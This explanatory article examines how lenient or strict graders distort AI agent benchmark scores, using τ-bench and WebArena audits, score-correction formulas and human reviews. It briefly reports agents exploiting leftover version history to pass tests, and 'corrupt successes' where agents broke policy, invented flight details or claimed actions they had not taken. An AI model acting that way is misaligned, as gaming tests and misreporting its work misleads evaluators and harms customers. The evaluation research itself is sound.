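# Lenient grading and partial credit in AI agent benchmarks

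## How an agent's run becomes a score

An AI agent is a language model that can take actions such as opening web pages, running commands, editing files or changing database records, often over dozens of steps. An agent benchmark consists of a set of tasks and a grader, which is the program, model or person that scores each attempt. The main result is usually the share of tasks that the grader passed. Developers use this figure to compare models, and *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) lists deployment decisions, safety certifications and claims of regulatory compliance among the things that depend on it.

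The score depends on the grader as well as the agent. Many graders pass some wrong or unfinished work, which pushes the score above the agent's real success rate, and also reject some good work, which pushes it down.

### One run, from task to grade

For a task in which a customer asks an airline's agent to book a flight, the benchmark supplies an environment with a copy of a booking database, tools for searching and reserving, and perhaps a second language model that plays the customer. Software called a scaffold carries the model's requests to the tools and returns the results, so the benchmark always measures the model and scaffold together. The run ends when the agent stops or reaches its step limit. It produces a transcript, which records every message and tool call, and an outcome, which is the final state of the environment. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* uses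 a flight booking to show why the difference matters. The transcript may end with "Your flight has been booked", but the outcome is whether the database holds a reservation.

The grader then applies one or more success checks. A text match compares the agent's answer with a stored answer or checks whether it contains that answer. A final-state match compares the database, files or settings at the end of the run with those a correct run should leave. Programming tasks usually use unit tests, which call the agent's code and compare the results with the expected ones. An LLM judge is a language model that reads the task and the transcript or screenshots, then returns a verdict. A rubric divides the task into criteria, often with different weights, and a person or an LLM judge awards points for each.

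All of these methods are substitutes for asking whether the agent did the job, so they can produce false passes and false fails. A false pass is an unsuccessful run that the grader scored as a success, and a false fail is a successful run that it scored as a failure. *Agentic Reward Modeling* (2026) describes a false fail from OSWorld-Verified, a benchmark of desktop tasks with scripted checks. An agent saved a picture as "Mount Huashan.jpg", and the script rejected it because its list of allowed names included "Huashan Mountain.jpg" and "Mount Hua.jpg" but not that one. Two annotators found 37 and 35 false fails among the rejected runs, and a check of every accepted run found no false passes.

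Errors of this kind can be large. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing published research results. Anthropic then found, among other faults, that the grader marked "96.12" wrong because the expected answer was "96.124991…". After repairs, the score rose to 95%, though part of the increase came from clearer task descriptions and a less restrictive scaffold rather than from corrected grading.

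*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025), a checklist for benchmark builders, defines two conditions that a benchmark must meet. Outcome validity means that an agent gets a positive grade if and only if it accomplished the task. Task validity means that an agent can accomplish the task if and only if it has the ability the benchmark is meant to measure. A perfect grader ensures only outcome validity. In some of its internal tests, Anthropic saw Claude gain an unfair advantage by reading the version history that earlier attempts had left in the environment. A grader could correctly pass such a run, and the score would still overstate the model's ability. Task validity also fails when a web service cuts off a capable agent for sending too many requests.

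### From single grades to a percentage

Partial credit gives an agent points for completing some parts of a task, even if it does not complete the whole task. An all-or-nothing score is the share of tasks on which the agent met every requirement. Anthropic recommends partial credit for tasks with several components, arguing that a support agent that identifies the problem and verifies the customer but fails to process the refund is better than one that fails immediately. That is a good reason when the aim is to improve an agent. But neither agent gives the customer a refund, and a reader who mistakes the average number of points for a success rate will overestimate how often the agent does.

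Inspect, an evaluation tool from the UK AI Security Institute, converts "correct" to 1, "partial" to 0.5, and "incorrect" and "no answer" to 0 by default, according to its *custom scorers* page. It then calculates metrics such as "accuracy" from these numbers, so an accuracy of 50% can mean that the agent solved half the tasks or that it half-solved every one. However, Inspect's built-in model grader gives partial credit only if the user turns it on.

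Evaluators must also decide whether to score crashed runs. In an example from UK AISI's *Scoring Policy*, grading one crashed run's unfinished state as incorrect adds the run to the denominator and lowers accuracy from 1/2 to 1/3.

Repeated attempts give a lenient grader more chances to pass a failed run. Because agents behave differently from run to run, some benchmarks report pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. Suppose a grader wrongly passes one in five failed attempts, and an agent cannot do a given task at all. If the grader's errors are independent, the agent will get at least one pass in ten attempts 89% of the time. Real errors tend to repeat on the same task, which makes the effect smaller, but extra attempts never lower the chance of a false pass.

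### The score formula

Two rates describe a grader that returns pass or fail. The true pass rate, TPR, is the share of truly successful runs that it passes. The false pass rate, FPR, is the share of truly failed runs that it passes. Let *p* be the agent's true success rate. Successful runs make up a share *p* of the total and the grader passes a fraction TPR of them; failed runs make up the remaining 1 − *p* and the grader passes a fraction FPR of those. The reported score *S* is the sum:

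*S* = *p*·TPR + (1 − *p*)·FPR

Consider a grader with a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.2, and give it 100 runs from each of two agents.

| | Weak agent | Strong agent |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that truly succeeded | 20 | 80 |
| Successful runs that the grader passes | 18 | 72 |
| Failed runs that the grader passes | 16 | 4 |
| Reported score | 34% | 76% |

The weak agent gains 14 points because it has many failures for the grader to pass by mistake, and the strong agent loses 4 because it has many successes for the grader to reject. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the crossover point, the true success rate at which these errors cancel, which in these terms is FPR/(FPR + 1 − TPR). Here that is 0.2/0.3, so the grader overstates an agent's success rate if the true rate is below two thirds and understates it if the true rate is above two thirds.

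The gap between the two agents also shrinks, from 60 points to 42. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) shows that, in general, the measured difference equals the true difference multiplied by the grader's true positive rate minus its false positive rate, which is 0.7 here. So a lenient grader can make a benchmark look easier than it is and progress on it look slower.

In the formula, an agent that never succeeds has *p* = 0, so its score equals the FPR. Auditors therefore run a do-nothing agent, one that takes no useful action, because any points it earns on tasks that require some action are false passes. The test is easy to run, but it covers only empty runs, and a grader that rejects those may still pass a confidently worded, well-formatted wrong answer.

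### Correcting the score, and when that fails

With both error rates in hand, one can solve for the true success rate:

*p* = (*S* − FPR)/(TPR − FPR)

The correction turns a score of 34% into (0.34 − 0.20)/0.7, or 20%, and a score of 76% into 80%. Lee and colleagues credit the correction to a 1978 paper by Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen, who wanted to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test.

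The correction assumes the error rates are known. In practice, someone has to estimate them by labelling a sample of runs by hand, and the uncertainty in those estimates carries over to the corrected score. For the weak agent above, the corrected score is 20%. With 100 hand-labelled successes and 100 hand-labelled failures, the variance formula that Lee and colleagues use gives a margin of about 9 points either way, even with an unlimited supply of graded runs.

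The uncertainty grows sharply when the two rates are close, because the variance is proportional to 1/(TPR − FPR)². For a grader with a TPR of 0.6 and an FPR of 0.4, the same 200 labels leave an uncertainty of about 40 points either way, which is too wide to be useful. If the rates are equal, the grader passes good and bad runs equally often, so every agent gets the same score and the correction can't recover the true success rate. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) therefore states the correction with the condition that TPR exceeds FPR.

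Anyone who corrects several agents' scores with one pair of rates also assumes that the grader errs equally often on all of them. Lee and colleagues think it is reasonable to treat the rates as stable because the same judge grades every run with the same prompt, and they show that the correction then still works when the share of successes changes. But agents can fail in different ways, and some failures are harder to spot. In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026) compared the LLM judge of WebVoyager, a benchmark of tasks on live websites, with their own stricter verifier, which is also a language model. Among the runs that the verifier marked as failures, the judge passed 60% of those by Fara-7B, a small browsing agent, and 72% of those by an agent built on GPT-5.

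*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that correcting two models' scores with the same judge error rates can make the comparison between them less accurate. Its data are exam answers rather than agent runs, but the arithmetic is the same. On biology questions, Gemma 3 was truly 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but the raw verdicts of one LLM judge put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models with a single pair of error rates put Gemma 33 points behind, with a 95% interval entirely on the wrong side of zero. The judge was far worse at telling right from wrong in Gemma's answers, where TPR − FPR was about 0.09, than in Qwen's, where it was 0.38. Using separate error rates for each model removed the confident mistake, but the interval then ran from −64 to +53 points, so the remedy for a grader this weak is a better grader.

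### Why agreement with humans does not settle it

Benchmark builders often defend an LLM judge with a single number, the share of runs on which its verdict matched a human's. In the same notation that number is

agreement = *p*·TPR + (1 − *p*)·(1 − FPR)

so it mixes the two error rates in proportions that depend on how often the agents in the sample succeeded. When nearly all of them did, the FPR hardly counts.

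In *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025), 14 language models judged feedback that other models had written on students' faulty Python programs. Most judges accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback, but they also accepted more than 75% of the invalid feedback (the false positive rate, or FPR). Because only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid, a judge with exactly those rates would still agree with the human experts on about 91% of items, slightly less than the 92.5% for a program that accepted everything.

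The LLM judge of legal answers in *Beyond Case Law* (2026) agreed with human raters on 88.3% of answers. It wrongly accepted 0.9% of all answers and correctly rejected 27.1%, so its false positive rate (FPR) was about 3%. Nearly all its errors were correct answers it failed, for instance ones that were consistent with the facts but underspecified. Measured by agreement alone, it looks slightly worse than a judge that accepts three quarters of the bad work.

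Agreement rates can also mislead within a single benchmark, as in the WebVoyager comparison. The judge agreed with the reference verdict of Rosset and colleagues on 63% of Fara-7B's runs and 78% of the GPT-5 agent's, although its false positive rate was higher for the GPT-5 agent. That agent succeeded more often, so the judge had fewer failed runs to mistake for successes.

Precision, the share of passes that are correct, depends partly on how often the agent truly succeeds, so it doesn't measure the FPR. In the worked example the FPR is 20% for both agents, yet 16 of the weak agent's 34 passes are false, against 4 of the strong agent's 76. *VeriCUA* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports the same effect in measured data, taking each benchmark's official grader as the reference. Its baseline judge, a model that reads screenshots, had an FPR of 27.9% on the desktop benchmark OSWorld and 24.8%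 on ScienceBoard, a benchmark of scientific software. The judge's precision was 68.2% on OSWorld and 42.9% on ScienceBoard. The paper's other figures imply that about 45% of the OSWorld runs truly succeeded, against about 24% on ScienceBoard.

Published papers do not always label a judge's error rates clearly. *CUA-Universe* (2026) reports a "false-negative rate" of 5.2% for its judge, because 25 of the 480 runs the judge rejected were fully successful. This is the share of rejections that were wrong, not the share of successful runs that were rejected. Calculating the second share also requires the number of successful runs the judge accepted.

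Some researchers use Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that two graders would reach by chance. Caban found no chance-corrected figure of any kind in 26 of 55 papers on agent evaluation. Kappa also varies with the share of successes, as Collot and colleagues point out. They prefer balanced accuracy, the average of TPR and 1 − FPR, which does not vary with it. Balanced accuracy is a sensible way to choose a judge for ranking agents, but it doesn't show whether a judge inflates scores. A grader with a TPR of 1.0 and an FPR of 0.4 overstates the score of every imperfect agent, while one with a TPR of 0.6 and an FPR of 0 understates the score of every agent that ever succeeds, yet both have a balanced accuracy of 0.8.

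Both rates have to be calculated from labelled runs. Checking only the runs a grader passed gives its precision and a count of false passes. It doesn't give the FPR, because that also depends on the total number of true failures, which is unknown until someone checks a sample of the runs the grader rejected.

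## τ-bench: customer-service tasks passed by doing nothing

On τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark that the software company Sierra launched in June 2024, an agent that did nothing outscored a working one. The original benchmark has 50 tasks set at an airline and 115 at an online shop. In each, the agent talks to a customer simulated by a second language model and has tools for reading and changing the company's database. It must also follow a written policy. The airline's policy, for instance, forbids any change to a basic economy ticket and forbids cancelling it more than 24 hours after booking.

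The grader compares the final state of the database with the expected state, which it gets by replaying the actions in the task's answer key on a fresh copy of the database. On some tasks, it also uses a text match to check that the agent told the customer something required, such as a number. The grader doesn't use a language model, and the agent can reach the expected state through any sequence of actions.

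### Why an idle agent passes

Some of the simulated customers ask for things the policy forbids. In an example from Zhu and colleagues, whose 2025 checklist study included τ-bench, a customer wants to cancel a flight and get a refund. The agent should look up the booking, see that the ticket is non-refundable, and refuse. A refusal changes nothing in the database, so the correct final state is the same as the starting state. The task also doesn't require the agent's reply to contain any particular text. An agent that quits immediately, without looking up the booking or answering the customer, therefore passes because it also leaves the database unchanged.

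Zhu and colleagues found that an agent can pass 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks by doing nothing. Their do-nothing agent therefore scored 38% on the airline set, against 35% for an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4o. τ-bench also reports pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all of *k* attempts at a task. This normally falls as *k* grows, but the do-nothing agent's airline score stays at 38% for every *k*, making it look perfectly reliable.

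A second trivial agent prints the entire database. It passes the text check on another 2% of airline tasks and 3.6% of retail tasks, because the required text appears word for word in the data. Its total scores are 40% on airline tasks and 9.6% on retail tasks.

The 38% doesn't measure how much τ-bench overstates a real agent's success rate, because an agent that checks the booking and explains the refusal has earned its pass. The database check also catches agents that give in to the customer. Since the GPT-4o agent scored less than 38%, it must have failed some tasks that an idle agent passes, most likely by making a change it should have refused. But the grader can't distinguish a reasoned refusal from a run in which the agent misread the booking, or promised a refund and never issued it.

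Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SABER*, reviewed all the airline and retail tasks by hand and found some achievable tasks whose answer keys were empty by mistake. In one, the agent should have cancelled a reservation, and in another it should have moved a four-flight trip to new dates and charged the customer's card. Because the keys were empty, an agent that made these changes failed, while one that did nothing passed.

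Other answer keys required something the policy forbids, such as a $150 certificate for a delayed passenger who did not want to change or cancel the flight. Cuadron and colleagues estimate that errors in the tasks capped scores at about 70% on the airline set and 92% on the retail set. They also judged the customer's instructions too vague in 31 of the 50 airline tasks and 53 of the 115 retail tasks. In one task, the customer wants to pay with "the credit card" but has two on file, and the grader accepts only one.

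After they corrected the answer keys and clarified the instructions, GPT-5's airline score rose from 45.3% to 78.9% and Claude Sonnet 4's from 51.3% to 72.1%. The clearer instructions probably account for part of the rise. Still, for agents this capable, the airline set's faults lowered scores more than they raised them, even though an agent that did nothing could score 38%.

### Successes that broke the rules

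A matching database also shows little about how an active agent reached that state. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) call a run a "corrupt success" if it reaches the correct final state but violates the required procedure. They ran three models four times on each τ-bench task and had GPT-5 judge each run from the policy, the answer key information and the full transcript.

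The judge's verdicts feed six gates, each of which sets the score to zero if the agent fails it:

- **Policy compliance:** the agent's actions obey the policy.
- **Policy faithfulness:** what the agent tells the customer about the policy is true.
- **Execution consistency:** the agent really did what it claims to have done.
- **Data faithfulness:** the prices, dates and other details it reports match what its tools returned.
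- **Intent adherence:** it respects the customer's stated wishes.
- **Question fulfilment:** it answers every direct question or explains why it can't.

A run counts as a gated success only if τ-bench passed it and it clears all six.

| | Retail, original | Retail, gated | Airline, original | Airline, gated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.44 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 0.61 | 0.27 | 0.48 | 0.30 |
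| Mistral-Large-3 | 0.68 | 0.16 | 0.40 | 0.09 |

About 27% of GPT-5's successes and more than three quarters of Mistral's failed at least one gate. Mistral is ahead of Kimi on the original retail score but well behind it on the gated score.

These results depend on the judge, so the researchers checked its decisions by hand. They reviewed all 131 airline passes it had disqualified and agreed with about 94% to 95% of its decisions, depending on the model. Some of the judge's mistakes were over minor differences in wording, such as treating "forfeited" and "non-refundable" as different claims. Restoring the wrongly disqualified runs would raise the gated airline scores by less than two points. The researchers also checked a random sample of 150 of the judge's other findings and confirmed 89.3% of them.

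Both checks cover only violations the judge reported, not those it missed, so the gated scores may still be too high. GPT-5 was also one of the three agents, and these checks would not show whether it graded its own runs leniently.

A more basic objection is that following procedure and reaching the result are different things to measure. Suppose an agent misquotes a baggage rule but then makes the change the customer wanted, as the policy allows. If the question is whether the booking is right, the agent succeeded. On this view, the fall from 0.68 to 0.16 is not a count of false passes, because τ-bench was never meant to grade everything the agent said. Cao and colleagues also acknowledge that the gates ignore severity, so a misquoted rule counts against the agent as much as a forbidden cancellation.

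The objection is weaker where the violation harms the customer. A customer who is told the wrong refund amount has been badly served, even if the database is correct. False statements about data or policy made up 55% of Mistral's violations on the airline tasks, including miscalculated refunds and invented flight details. GPT-5's most common violation on those tasks, at 35%, was taking actions that broke the policy. The gated score is therefore best read as a second measurement, of how often an agent both gets the right result and behaves properly, rather than as a corrected version of the first score.

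Some of the passes that Cao and colleagues examined were accidental. The simulated customer occasionally put the marker that ends the conversation in the same message as its "yes" to a proposed action, so the run stopped before the agent could act. If the action would have been wrong, the unchanged database matched the answer key and the agent passed.

### Runs that were never graded

The opposite error appeared on HAL, a public leaderboard that runs many models through the same benchmarks. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) reports that HAL's general-purpose agent, the Generalist, scored 30% on the airline tasks with GPT-5, 20% with OpenAI's o3 and 10% with DeepSeek R1. All three scores are below the 38% that Zhu and colleagues got with an agent that did nothing.

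Liu (2026), in *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, found that how the runs ended was a large part of the explanation. τ-bench grades a run only if it formally finishes, which happens when the agent transfers the customer to a human or the simulated customer replies with a stop marker. The Generalist typically worked through the task, sent one closing message and exited. The simulated customer usually did not reply with the marker, so the grader never compared the databases, and HAL recorded the run as a failure. The grader scored only 51% of the Generalist's runs, compared with 98% for Tool-Calling, a scaffold written for this benchmark.

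Liu then replayed the agent's recorded actions and applied τ-bench's own rule to the ungraded runs. On the 41 tasks whose answer key reads or changes the database, the Generalist's score rose from 0.30 to 0.43. Across the nine models HAL had run with both scaffolds, Tool-Calling's 13-point lead became a tie.

However, most of the gain came from tasks whose answer key only reads the database. On these tasks, the grader passes any run that leaves the database unchanged, even if the agent did nothing. On tasks that require a change, the score rose from 0.28 to 0.33, and the agent had made the required change itself in each of the 23 newly passed runs. That five-point increase is solid evidence that HAL had understated the agent's performance. The rest of the gain shows that HAL had graded the two scaffolds differently, but it doesn't show how many of the extra passes were deserved.

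Excluding the ungraded runs would have caused a different error. If the 51% figure holds for these 41 tasks, dividing the Generalist's passes by its graded runs alone gives about 0.59, well above the 0.43 it earned once Liu had graded every run. *MAD-OPD* (2026), which uses τ²-bench to test a training method, excludes runs that fail to execute, but repeats any evaluation in which fewer than 90% of runs execute normally. *AGIBenchmark* (2026) sets a more cautious rule of reporting two scores when runs remain unscorable, one counting all of those runs as failures and the other counting them all as successes. For the Generalist, that would have given a range of roughly 0.30 to 0.79, too wide to conclude that it was worse than Tool-Calling. Liu proposes printing the share of graded runs next to every score.

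HAL's archived records had a related fault. τ-bench builds the expected database by replaying the answer key through the same software object that logs the agent's actions. HAL saved the combined list as the agent's own actions. Liu found these replayed actions in 68% of 2,334 airline records. In 58 of them, the agent had used no tools but the record showed the complete correct sequence, so anyone auditing the action list would have thought the agent had carried it out.

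HAL's maintainers confirmed the findings in October 2026 and now label the Generalist's airline scores as lower bounds that are not directly comparable with Tool-Calling's. As of November 3, they had not changed the scores themselves.

### What later versions repaired

The successor, *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, June 2025), kept the database and text checks and added others that a task can use, including whether the agent took particular actions and whether a plain-language statement about the conversation is true. These can close the gap, since a task could require the agent to look up the booking before refusing. Where a task relies on the database check alone, an agent that does nothing can still pass if the request should be refused.

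An agent cannot pass the new telecom tasks by doing nothing. Each task starts with one or more faults on the customer's phone, such as airplane mode being on, and the grader checks that the service works at the end. The program that generates the tasks verifies that the problem remains until every step of the solution has been carried out. Reviewers also found the simulated customer more reliable, with errors serious enough to prevent success in 6% of telecom conversations, compared with 13% for airline and 12% for retail.

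Repairs to the older tasks took longer. Barres and colleagues describe a review of the airline and retail tasks for vague instructions and multiple valid solutions, but Cuadron and colleagues reported late in 2025 that the answer-key errors persisted in τ²-bench. They released a corrected set, τ-Bench Verified. HAL now warns on its *Benchmark* page for the original airline set that 24 of the 50 tasks have known problems, and offers the other 26 as a cleaner subset. Sierra added fixes from outside users when it released τ³-bench in March 2026, and *MAD-OPD* reports more than 75 repaired airline and retail tasks in the current code.

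Each repair also changes what a score means. Release 1.0.0 of the τ²-bench code substantially revised the success checks for 14 of the 50 airline tasks. When Liu regraded 800 old runs under the new checks, 77 verdicts changed, some from pass to fail and others from fail to pass. Models' scores changed by −7 to +2.5 points, and GPT-4.1 mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet swapped places in the ranking.

The regrading tool itself failed to recognise the format of four telecom files and rebuilt the environment without the customer's phone tools. Scores for those files fell by 59 to 82 points, in one case from 0.99 to 0.17, and the tool reported the lower scores without raising an error. Since release 2.0.0, the τ²-bench leaderboard has kept results from the 1.x and 2.0 versions on separate tabs, with a warning that they are not comparable.

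## WebArena: text matching that is both too loose and too strict

On most τ-bench tasks, the grader compares databases and can ignore the agent's wording, but many WebArena tasks produce only a written reply, which the grader has to check for correctness. *WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023) describes 812 tasks on working copies of an online shop, the shop's administration pages, a Reddit-style forum, the code-hosting service GitLab and a map. Whoever runs the benchmark hosts the sites, so their content doesn't change between runs as it would on the live web. An agent might have to find out when the user last bought shampoo, or post a question in a forum. The best agent at launch, built on GPT-4, scored 10.59%.

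### How the grader reads a reply

WebArena checks written answers in three ways. Exact match passes a reply only if it is identical to the stored answer. "Must include" passes any reply that contains the stored text. Fuzzy match uses a language model, originally GPT-3.5, to check whether the reply conveys each key point of the stored answer.

For tasks that open or change something, a page-state check finds the relevant page or web address and checks it for the required content. For example, if the task was to ask the New York forum whether you need a car in the city, the check opens the newest post and confirms that it is in the right forum and contains the question.

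Zhou and colleagues chose to reward answers that contain the right content and not to penalise extra content. They reasoned that the questions call for specific facts and that exact phrasing matters less. This choice affects a large part of the benchmark. In *Surfer 2*, Andreux, Bakler and colleagues (2025) count 176 must-include tasks and 45 exact-match tasks.

One question in Zhu and colleagues' checklist study is how long it takes to walk from MIT to Harvard and then drive to Boston's Logan airport. The stored answer is 63 minutes. If the grader applied "must include" to the number 63, it would pass "53, 63 or 73 minutes, depending on the route", and even "not 63 minutes", because both contain the number. It would fail "one hour and three minutes", which is correct. Exact match would reject the list of guesses, but it would also reject "It takes 63 minutes".

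WebArena graded this question with the model judge, which should be able to handle all of these replies. In the run that Zhu and colleagues describe, the agent answered that the walk takes 45 minutes and the drive 8, which makes 53. The judge passed this answer, although a simple search for the correct total, "63", would have caught the error.

Page-state checks are lenient in another way because, as Zhu and colleagues note, they inspect only the content relevant to the task. An agent that posted the right question but also deleted someone else's comment could therefore pass.

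### The size of the overstatement

Zhu and colleagues estimate that WebArena overstates agents' performance by 1.4% to 5.2%. They attribute this to a must-include check that ignores irrelevant extra content and a model judge that accepts an empty reply when the stored answer is "N/A".

About 4% of WebArena's tasks are impossible by design. One asks for the shop's contact number, and the agent is supposed to report that the website doesn't give it. Because the judge accepts an empty answer on these tasks, an agent that does nothing passes 4.4% of the benchmark.

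That was a high floor when the best agent scored 10.59%. The GPT-4 agent also wrongly declared about 55% of the feasible tasks impossible. Such an agent will pass many of the impossible tasks whether or not it looked for the phone number. For agents that score 60% or more, the floor is a much smaller part of the result. As with τ-bench's refusals, an agent that searched properly and found nothing deserves to pass.

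### Correct runs that the grader failed

Agent developers soon found that the grader also rejected correct answers. *AgentOccam* (2024) reports that exact match rejected "The phone number is 4125785000" because the stored answer was the bare number, and "778 m" because the stored answer was "778m". Some tasks contain typos that the agent must reproduce exactly, although a capable model will usually correct them. On others, the grader checks for text in an email field at the end of the run. Agents that submitted the email failed because submitting it emptied the field.

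Some stored answers were wrong. *VisualAgentBench* (2024) selected 165 tasks for a smaller version called WebArena-Lite and corrected 39 of them. For example, it changed the answer for the customer with the fifth most completed orders from Jane Doe to Matt Baker. It also replaced "exact match" with "must include" or "fuzzy match", which removes false fails but makes the check looser.

Two audits in 2026 counted false fails. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, July 2026) covered 150 public recordings of runs that five benchmarks had marked as failures. GPT-5.5 and a Claude Sonnet model each labelled every run from its screenshots, actions and reasoning. Two groups of people then labelled 104 of the runs, including all 74 on which the models disagreed, without seeing the models' answers. A majority vote settled the remaining disputes. The other 46 runs kept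 the label on which both models agreed.

| Benchmark | Failed runs audited | False fails | Broken tasks | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld (desktop software) | 57 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| WebArena | 23 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| VisualWebArena (web tasks that need images) | 23 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| WorkArena (business software) | 24 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| AssistantBench (questions on the open web) | 23 | 0 | 5 | 2 |
| All | 150 | 16 | 7 | 5 |

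Overall, 15.3% of the fail verdicts were wrong (95% interval 10.4% to 22.0%). This counts both false fails and broken tasks, such as one that asked for the battery level of a virtual machine that had no battery data. WebArena had no broken tasks in the sample but had the highest share of false fails, at 21.7%. In one false fail, the agent had correctly listed the five posts, out of the top ten in the books forum, that recommended a single book.

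Five runs are too few to estimate a rate precisely. The Wilson formula, which Dong and colleagues use for their totals, gives a range of about 10% to 42% for WebArena alone. The labelling was also hard, since the two models' labels differed on the verdict or the type of failure for nearly half of the runs. The sample includes only rejected runs, so it can't reveal any false passes.

The comparison between benchmarks doesn't show that text matching is the only cause of grading errors either. WorkArena's grader checks fields in business records and made no detected errors, but OSWorld's grader also checks the final state of the system and rejected eight valid solutions.

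A larger review of the WebArena tasks followed in October. In *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite*, Gan, He and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-5.5 on all 165 tasks in four settings and reviewed every run that the grader had failed. The agent kept a running memory of its progress in every setting and had a limit of either 15 or 25 steps. In two settings, it also received written guidance on how to do similar tasks. Reviewers changed a fail to a pass only when evidence beyond the agent's own claim to have finished, such as screenshots or the state of the website, showed that it had met the requirements.

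| Setting | Passes, original grader | Passes, after human review |
|---|---|---|
| Memory only, 15 steps | 49 (29.70%) | 58 (35.15%) |
| Memory and guidance, 15 steps | 49 (29.70%) | 61 (36.97%) |
| Memory only, 25 steps | 43 (26.06%) | 57 (34.55%) |
| Memory and guidance, 25 steps | 51 (30.91%) | 63 (38.18%) |

The reviewers found that 47 of the 468 rejected runs (10%) were false fails, and scores rose by 5.45 to 8.49 points. If every original pass was correct, the grader's true pass rate was between 75% and 85%. The 10% is about half the share that Dong and colleagues found on the full benchmark. WebArena-Lite's earlier corrections and the small size of the July sample may each explain part of the difference.

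The false fails also distorted comparisons between settings. On the original scores, the agent without guidance seemed to do worse with more steps, passing 43 tasks instead of 49. After the review, the totals were 57 and 58. At 15 steps, guidance originally seemed to make no difference. After the review, the agent with guidance was three tasks ahead, but that gain is too small to be statistically significant.

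Zhu and colleagues estimated an overstatement, and Gan and colleagues found an understatement. Neither study measured both errors on the same runs, and the balance between them depends on the agent, so it would be wrong to subtract one figure from the other.

### WebArena Verified

The software company ServiceNow maintains a repaired version of the benchmark. The paper *WebArena Verified* describes how its developers audited all 812 tasks, repaired faulty checks and clarified ambiguous instructions. They also removed the must-include check and the model judge. Agents now return a structured record with separate fields for the type of task, the outcome and the data. The grader converts dates, currencies and similar values to a standard form and then requires an exact match, so "Jan" matches "January" but a list padded with guesses fails.

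ServiceNow's *Welcome to WebArena-Verified* describes a false pass that this prevents. An agent that should retrieve some data misunderstands the request, opens the right page and stops. The original grader passes the run because the agent reached the page. The new one fails it because the agent reported the task as navigation rather than retrieval. Agents must also report a specific status, such as "not found" or "permission denied", instead of "N/A".

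An exact comparison needs a question with one checkable answer, and some of the original tasks didn't have one. ServiceNow's *Removing LLM-Based Evaluation* describes one such task, which asked for the main criticisms of a product. The developers changed it to ask for the titles of all reviews with two stars or fewer. A program can grade that reliably, which improves outcome validity, but the task now tests a narrower ability because the agent no longer has to work out what the reviewers were criticising.

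Other rewordings lose less. One task asked for the "full address" of every US international airport within 60 km of Niagara Falls. Agents interpreted that phrase differently, and the new version asks for the name, state and zip code instead. ServiceNow's *v1.0.0*, the notes on that release, presents one agent's old reply as an example of the confusion over format. But the reply named only the airport at Buffalo and left out the one at Niagara Falls, which the sample answer in the new format includes, and a clearer format makes such an omission easier to see.

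The repairs reduced false fails by about 11% on the one agent that ServiceNow's researchers evaluated, but they also introduced a new kind of false fail. When a task requires a change to a website, the new grader examines a log of the traffic between the browser and the site instead of the finished page. This lets anyone regrade an old run without the websites, but a run can pass only if the log contains a particular request. *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (2026) explains that Baya, a web agent, can create a requested forum post without sending the browser request that the grader looks for. Baya's developers therefore kept WebArena's older checks of the outcome for such tasks and combined them with the revised instructions.

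### When developers change the grader

Andreux and colleagues at H Company, which develops computer-use agents, instead replaced exact match and must include with a majority vote of five GPT-4.1 judges when evaluating their agent Surfer 2. They also reviewed the tasks by hand and corrected 71 of them. Some corrections were trivial, such as changing "canlled" to "cancelled", while others changed the right answer, such as changing an order count from 24 to 21. Surfer 2 scored 69.6% with these corrections and 67.4% without them.

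The corrections therefore added 2.2 points. Both scores rely on the five judges, however, so neither shows what Surfer 2 would have scored under the original text matching. Andreux and colleagues argue that the change is balanced. On 176 tasks, a judge can reject padded replies that "must include" would accept, and on 45 it is more lenient than "exact match".

The effect on an agent's score depends on what the agent wrote, not just on the number of tasks. An agent that seldom pads its replies gains little from a loose must-include check, so it loses little when the check is removed. The judges can also be more lenient than must-include on those 176 tasks, because must-include rejects correct answers written in another form, such as "one hour and three minutes".

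A majority vote helps only if the judges make different mistakes. If each of five judges independently passed 10% of bad replies, the majority would pass fewer than 1%, but if all five made the same mistakes, the rate would stay at 10%. Five copies of one model are likely to share many errors. Andreux and colleagues put the error rate of model-based grading at 5% to 10%, which is more than the 2.2 points they gained from correcting the tasks.

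Surfer 2 also has an internal judge, which was OpenAI's o3 on WebArena. It reviews each answer and sends the agent back to work if it rejects the answer. This process favours answers that a language model accepts, and other language models then grade them. Where o3 and GPT-4.1 are lenient about the same errors, the score will be too high.

Many of the developers' changes were justified. Anyone with the shop's data can check whether it holds 21 orders or 24. But developers have more reason to study their agent's failures than its passes. Each false fail they correct raises the score, while the false passes go uncorrected. This can happen without any intent to mislead. The human review by Gan and colleagues has the same limitation, because it corrected only failures and so could not lower a score.

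Gan and colleagues print the original and corrected scores side by side to prevent misreading. AgentOccam used a stricter test. It changed some of the checks, but when it compared its agent with others scored by the original grader, it gave zero to every run that a modified check had graded. Its agent still came out ahead, so the changes cannot explain its lead. Running the rival agents through the new grader would also make a comparison fair. Surfer 2 did not do this, so its claimed lead over the previous record of 67.4% reflects differences in both the agents and the graders.

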